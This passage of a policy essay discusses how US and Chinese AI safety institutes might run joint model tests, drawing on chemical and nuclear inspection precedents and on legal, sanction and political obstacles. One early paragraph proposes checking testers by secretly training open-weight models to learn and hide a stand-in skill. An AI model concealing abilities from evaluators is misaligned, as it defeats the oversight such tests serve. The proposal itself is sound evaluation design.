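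The first round would probably produce some large disagreements. The Shanghai and Beijing institutes reported very different figures for the same older models on overlapping biology questions, even though they work in the same country and language. Explaining such gaps in advance would leave the laboratories with less to argue about after a failed test.

A laboratory could still get a low score by not trying very hard, and it would be difficult to tell this from honest incompetence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tests the competence of chemistry laboratories by sending them samples without telling them the contents. A laboratory has to identify the relevant chemicals before the OPCW will rely on it.

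An AI version might use ten copies of an open-weight model. An institute in a third country would secretly train five of them to learn and hide a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one. Each laboratory would then try to identify those five. A laboratory that guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. A good score would show that a laboratory can find hidden abilities, though it might still lie later about a model that mattered to its government.

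Under mutual recognition, the United States would accept a pass from the Shanghai laboratory as if CAISI had issued it, and China would accept CAISI's passes in return. Developers would not need to have each model tested twice, but if they could choose between laboratories, they would have a reason to pick the more lenient one. An agreement could prevent that by assigning each model to a laboratory.

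Some rechecking would still be sensible. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so one team working at that speed would need almost two years to recheck 30 Chinese open-weight models. If three of the 30 had wrongly passed, a random sample of six would have about an even chance of including at least one of them. That might be enough to deter a laboratory that wanted to keep its recognition. Recognition of tests on closed models would rest almost entirely on trust.

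Chinese testers don't appear to have taken part in any multinational joint testing exercise. The international network of AI safety institutes published its third exercise in July 2025, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, none of them Chinese or American: Britain, France, the European Commission, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

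Britain, Singapore and Japan led the network's third joint testing exercise, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members ran the hacking evaluations. China was not among the network's founding members in November 2024. The network could invite the Shanghai laboratory to observe a future exercise, which would be simpler than Beijing and Washington starting their own. Singapore would be a plausible host because it already helps lead the work.

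Even companies under the same legal system find joint testing difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies had published a smaller exercise of this kind in August 2025. A Chinese developer and an American government laboratory would have all the same commercial worries, plus several political ones.

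### What chemical and nuclear inspections can teach

China already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to designate a national authority and to declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check that the plants' activities match the declarations. For plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals, the inspectors normally give 48 hours' notice.

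Several Chinese bodies share this work. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a national body coordinates the reception of inspectors and advises on legislation, while an office in MIIT handles daily business. Provincial governments and some cities and counties with large chemical industries have their own implementing bodies. The OPCW's entry for the Chinese National Authority lists the foreign ministry's address in Beijing, so the ministry appears to handle foreign contacts while MIIT deals with the factories.

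The government also prepares local governments and the chemical industry for inspections through training courses and guidance, according to a Chinese paper on the OPCW's website (2023). China had received 260 on-site inspections by June 2011, according to another page from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That is about 18 a year since the treaty took effect. Some probably concerned weapons that Japan had abandoned in China rather than Chinese factories.

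MIIT therefore has decades of experience bringing foreign inspectors into Chinese companies, which the CAC lacks. That is a good reason to include MIIT in any AI arrangement, even if the CAC leads the Chinese side. Officials from the chemical weapons office could advise the CAC on practical matters such as visas, escorts, protection of trade secrets and what to do when an inspector asks to see an undeclared room.

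Nuclear safeguards offer a different precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nearly all nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. China and the United States, as recognised nuclear powers, instead each give the agency a list of civilian facilities that leaves out military sites, and the agency chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect. An AI agreement could work the same way, with each government listing its commercial developers and leaving out its military. This would suit the invented clause, which covers only models that developers release.

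The comparison with AI fails in several places:

- **Measurement.** Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. There is no agreed unit for the help that a model gives to a would-be attacker.
- **Copying.** A chemical reactor stays where it is. Someone can copy a model's parameters onto a few drives, so an inspector who has checked one copy can't know how many others exist.
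- **Speed.** A factory takes months to rebuild, whereas a developer can retrain a model between two visits.
- **The ban itself.** Almost every country has agreed not to possess chemical weapons. China and the United States have not agreed that any AI model is forbidden.

AI models are easier to inspect than chemical samples in one respect, because a laboratory can keep a perfect copy of a model and test it again years later with better methods, while a chemical sample can degrade or run out. An agreement could require each developer to keep the tested version of a model in a sealed archive for later tests.

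The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows how reluctant governments are to accuse one another. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, declared or undeclared, in another member state, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspections under an AI agreement might be just as rare if they relied on one government accusing another. Routine checks, which imply no suspicion, would be more useful.

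A standing AI inspectorate would also need a parent organisation that both countries accept. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance but is willing to continue the bilateral dialogue. Camp and Bachman note that the two countries disagree about the role of multilateral bodies, and in early 2025 they saw signs that the Trump administration preferred to move away from such bodies. Beijing has since launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington regard as a rival to an American-led group. An inspectorate within that organisation would have little chance of access to American laboratories.

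### Laws, sanctions and fear of exposure

A Chinese engineer could break the law by answering an American tester's question too fully. China widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents, data and materials that bear on national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. The law does not define those interests precisely. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", official information that is not formally secret but could cause harm if it leaked. An explanation of why a model failed a hacking test might fall under either law.

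China's data laws could restrict the export of test records. Companies need a security assessment from the CAC before they send "important data" abroad, and the logs of an attack on a realistic copy of a Chinese power network might well count. The CAC's involvement in the tests would help here, because it could also clear the export of the results. But the CAC couldn't protect engineers from the Ministry of State Security, which enforces the Counter-Espionage Law, so that ministry would also have to approve the list of information that testers may share.

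American restrictions cause similar trouble. BAAI and Z.ai are both on the Entity List, which limits what Americans can send them. Z.ai was added in January 2025, when it was called Zhipu. CAISI was still able to download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because doing so sent no American technology to China. Joint work would involve transfers in both directions. Published test software such as Britain's Inspect is generally outside the export rules, but custom tools or advice on a model's weaknesses might require a licence.

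China would also have trouble testing the strongest American models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and later lifted the controls only on the one with stronger safeguards. Chinese testers can use many other American models through ordinary accounts, but they would then face all the problems of testing a service from outside.

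Individual researchers have their own reasons to avoid joint checks. Xiao wants meetings held online or in third countries so that experts can disagree openly without worrying about their employers, future travel or academic exchanges. An official invitation from both governments would reduce that worry, but it might not protect researchers if relations worsened.

Both governments also fear that a test will show a rival what they can do. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value safety talks for the insight they give into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to send people who reveal very little. A test can also expose weaknesses. If a Chinese laboratory missed an obvious hacking ability in a model, the Americans would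 learn that China's defenders might miss it too.

Open-weight models largely avoid this problem, because anyone can already study them. For closed models, the governments could share only whether a model passed, as in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. But that result alone would do little to help the two teams improve their methods, which is one of the main reasons for American and Chinese testers to work together.

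### What to attempt first

Most analysts of the talks would start with exchanges rather than limits on either country's models. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to meet regularly to share tests and precautions, with no concession expected in return. They would delay red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have built some trust. They would also exclude export controls and China's policy on open models from the agenda, because Beijing would see pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

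Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed an even smaller start at the October event, China Daily reported: "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, including what is already public, before the two governments negotiate what each must disclose. Chan still thought the channel should be official, because Chinese participants need approval from the top. Engineers have less to fear from a vague secrecy law when their leaders have approved an exchange.

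James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. The lack of data is a strong objection to signing the invented clause now, but parallel tests would supply some of that data. After a few rounds, negotiators would know how much results from two competent laboratories usually differ, and could set a pass mark that allowed for the difference.

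Others want the two countries to agree on more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, favours agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest constraints on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and military escalation.

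The cautious approach is easier to start, but it could continue for years without obliging anyone to test a model. Testers would have no breach to detect if neither government had promised anything. McGuire's approach would create obligations, but neither side could currently check many of them. The two approaches could work in sequence if the governments treated the exchanges as preparation and set a date to decide whether to go further.

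According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that testers need access to AI systems to assess their safety meaningfully, which people in Washington can easily interpret as a demand for sensitive American technology. The suspicion is understandable, because a tester with a model's parameters could copy them. But the researchers are right that testers need access, and their argument applies equally to Chinese models. If Beijing wants access to closed American models, it would have to offer comparable access to closed Chinese ones. China has already given foreigners much of the access that testers need by allowing its companies to publish their models' parameters, while the strongest American models remain closed, so Chinese negotiators may feel that Washington owes them something.

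Politics may decide how quickly joint checks can be arranged. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in other countries, according to Reuters. The two presidents still met, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Xiao's proposed joint technical working group would be modest enough to announce there. The announcement would be useful only if it named the agencies on each side and the first model they would test.
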